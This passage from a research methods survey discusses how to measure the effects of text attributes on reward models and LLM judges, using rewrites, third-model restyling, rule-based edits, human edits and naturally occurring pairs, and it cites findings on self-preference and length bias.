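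The adjustment can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Suppose positive reviews are more typical of Llama than negative ones even when people write both, and the reward model scores typical text higher. If 0.08 of the true effect of 0.20 arises this way, the adjusted estimate would be 0.12 even with a perfect rewriter. Comparing the likelihood under Llama of human-written texts with and without the attribute gives some warning of this. If the two groups differ clearly, the adjusted and unadjusted estimates measure different things, and a researcher should report both.

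Fein and colleagues warn that a correction fitted across all prompts may fail among responses to the same prompt. They tested an earlier length correction, which reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The formula above mostly avoids this problem by comparing each rewrite with its own original, but $\gamma$ may still differ between topics.

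Matching is an alternative to a fitted formula. The researcher keeps only the rewrites whose panel-relative likelihood is close to that of their originals. This doesn't assume a linear relationship, but it discards data and favors light edits, which may also change the attribute less.

The published tests of both approaches concern LLM judges. Awuni and colleagues found that adjusting for perplexity more than halved family preference, though this does not show that perplexity caused it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, matched answers on quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers from 20 models on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in such pairs, and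 subtracted a baseline from pairs that contained none of its answers. This baseline captures preferences unrelated to the judge's own text.

The matching was rough. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed between matched answers, so some matched answers probably differed in quality. In a check on 1,000 answers that were especially hard to separate, the automatic classification of pairs agreed with human groupings 79.8% of the time. Matching on likelihood avoids this scoring noise, but it works only as well as likelihood represents style.

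### Restyling by a third model

One control is to have a third model rewrite both the original and the rewrite in the same style before the reward model scores them. If the third model completely replaces both styles, any remaining difference in score comes from the attribute. The third model should be unrelated to the reward model, though a constant preference for its style would affect both scores equally and cancel out.

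Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried this on LLM judges. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other language models gives those answers. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in each pair in an attractive or humorous style. With the attractive style, self-preference fell by about three fifths for both Llama-3.1-8B (from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points) and Llama-3.1-70B (from 3.3 to 1.4).

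The larger reduction is more convincing. Chen and colleagues removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test because it had restyled the answers. With DeepSeek-V3 included, the scores for what appears to be the same pair of models were 21.6 and 0.4 points. So the choice of panel seems to change the scores by about 3 points, which is more than the fall from 3.3 to 1.4.

Both judges were also base models. In another comparison, self-preference was 25.6 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.2 for the assistant version, so restyling may have less self-preference to remove in the models that people normally use as judges. Restyling could also reduce measured self-preference by making good and bad answers harder to tell apart. The judge's and the panel's win rates would then both move towards 50%, even if the judge still recognized its own style. Chen and colleagues checked that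 the rewriting had little effect on meaning, which makes this less likely.

If restyling also removed three fifths of a reward model's style shift, a shift of 0.50 would still leave an error of 0.20 in a single-rewrite estimate. Some trace of the rewriter is bound to remain, just as traces of the source remain after any paraphrase.

The third model can also weaken or change the attribute. An attractive style would make negative reviews sound more positive, and any restyling is likely to alter formality, so a researcher has to check that the attribute remains, for example with a classifier or human readers. The control adds two generated texts per original, and it measures the attribute's effect in text written in the third model's style.

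### Checks without a rewriter

For some attributes, a fixed rule can replace the rewriter. A short program can append a sentence, remove bold type or introduce typos, so the two texts differ only in what the rule changed. This removes both the rewriter term and the relatedness effect, and it takes almost no compute.

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat uncertainty by placing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers. They measured accuracy as how often a reward model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, with and without the phrase. The phrase lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. The drops were 22.6 and 27.1 points for the two Llama-based models and 23.1 and 30.6 for the two Qwen-based ones. A language model's style cannot have caused the drop, because no model wrote the phrase.

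Rule-based edits can also reveal a preference for formatting. In the math problems that Wu and colleagues used, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered ranking accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%.

Editing responses with a fixed rule, such as inserting a hedging phrase, measures the effect of only that exact change. Reward models might score "probably" differently from "I'm not entirely sure", so a researcher should try several phrases. A fixed sentence may also fit badly into some responses, and the reward model may then penalize the poor fit instead of the attribute. This method doesn't work for attributes such as helpfulness, because no simple rule can make an explanation more helpful.

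A rewriter can be combined with a rule. In two conditions, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* kept only those of Gemma's rewrites that inserted exactly one word from a fixed list. Gemma still chose the word and its position, but could add little of its own style.

People can make edits too complex for a rule. They should follow the same instruction as the rewriter and work without AI help. Each person has a style, but the habits of many editors should partly average out, whereas a single model repeats the same habits in every text. The main drawback is cost. Yang and colleagues estimate that having people score their answers would have cost $5,000–7,500, compared with $77.81 for language models. Editing a text usually takes longer than scoring it.

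A modest number of human edits can check a larger set of model rewrites. Suppose people edit 200 of the originals, and the difference in reward between the human and model versions has a standard deviation of 1. This comparison would usually reveal an error of 0.20 in the model-based estimate, but not one of 0.05.

Naturally occurring pairs need no editing. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which one answer was at least 30% longer, used at least as much formatting, and lost the human vote. On average, their five reward models preferred the answer that humans chose in only 32.8% of pairs. This supports the view that reward models overvalue length and formatting, or something correlated with them. But the answers also differ in many other ways, and the longer ones may come disproportionately from models whose style the reward models favor.

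Natural pairs can also show whether rewrites change the intended attribute. When Liu and colleagues trained their internal signals without natural differences between responses, the signals moved in the expected direction for nearly every rewrite. But the signals' average correlation with natural differences in the same attributes was only 0.17, compared with 0.55 when training included those differences. Some drop was inevitable, because training no longer aimed at that correlation. Still, the low correlation suggests that much of what a rewrite changes inside a reward model differs from what changes when the attribute varies naturally.
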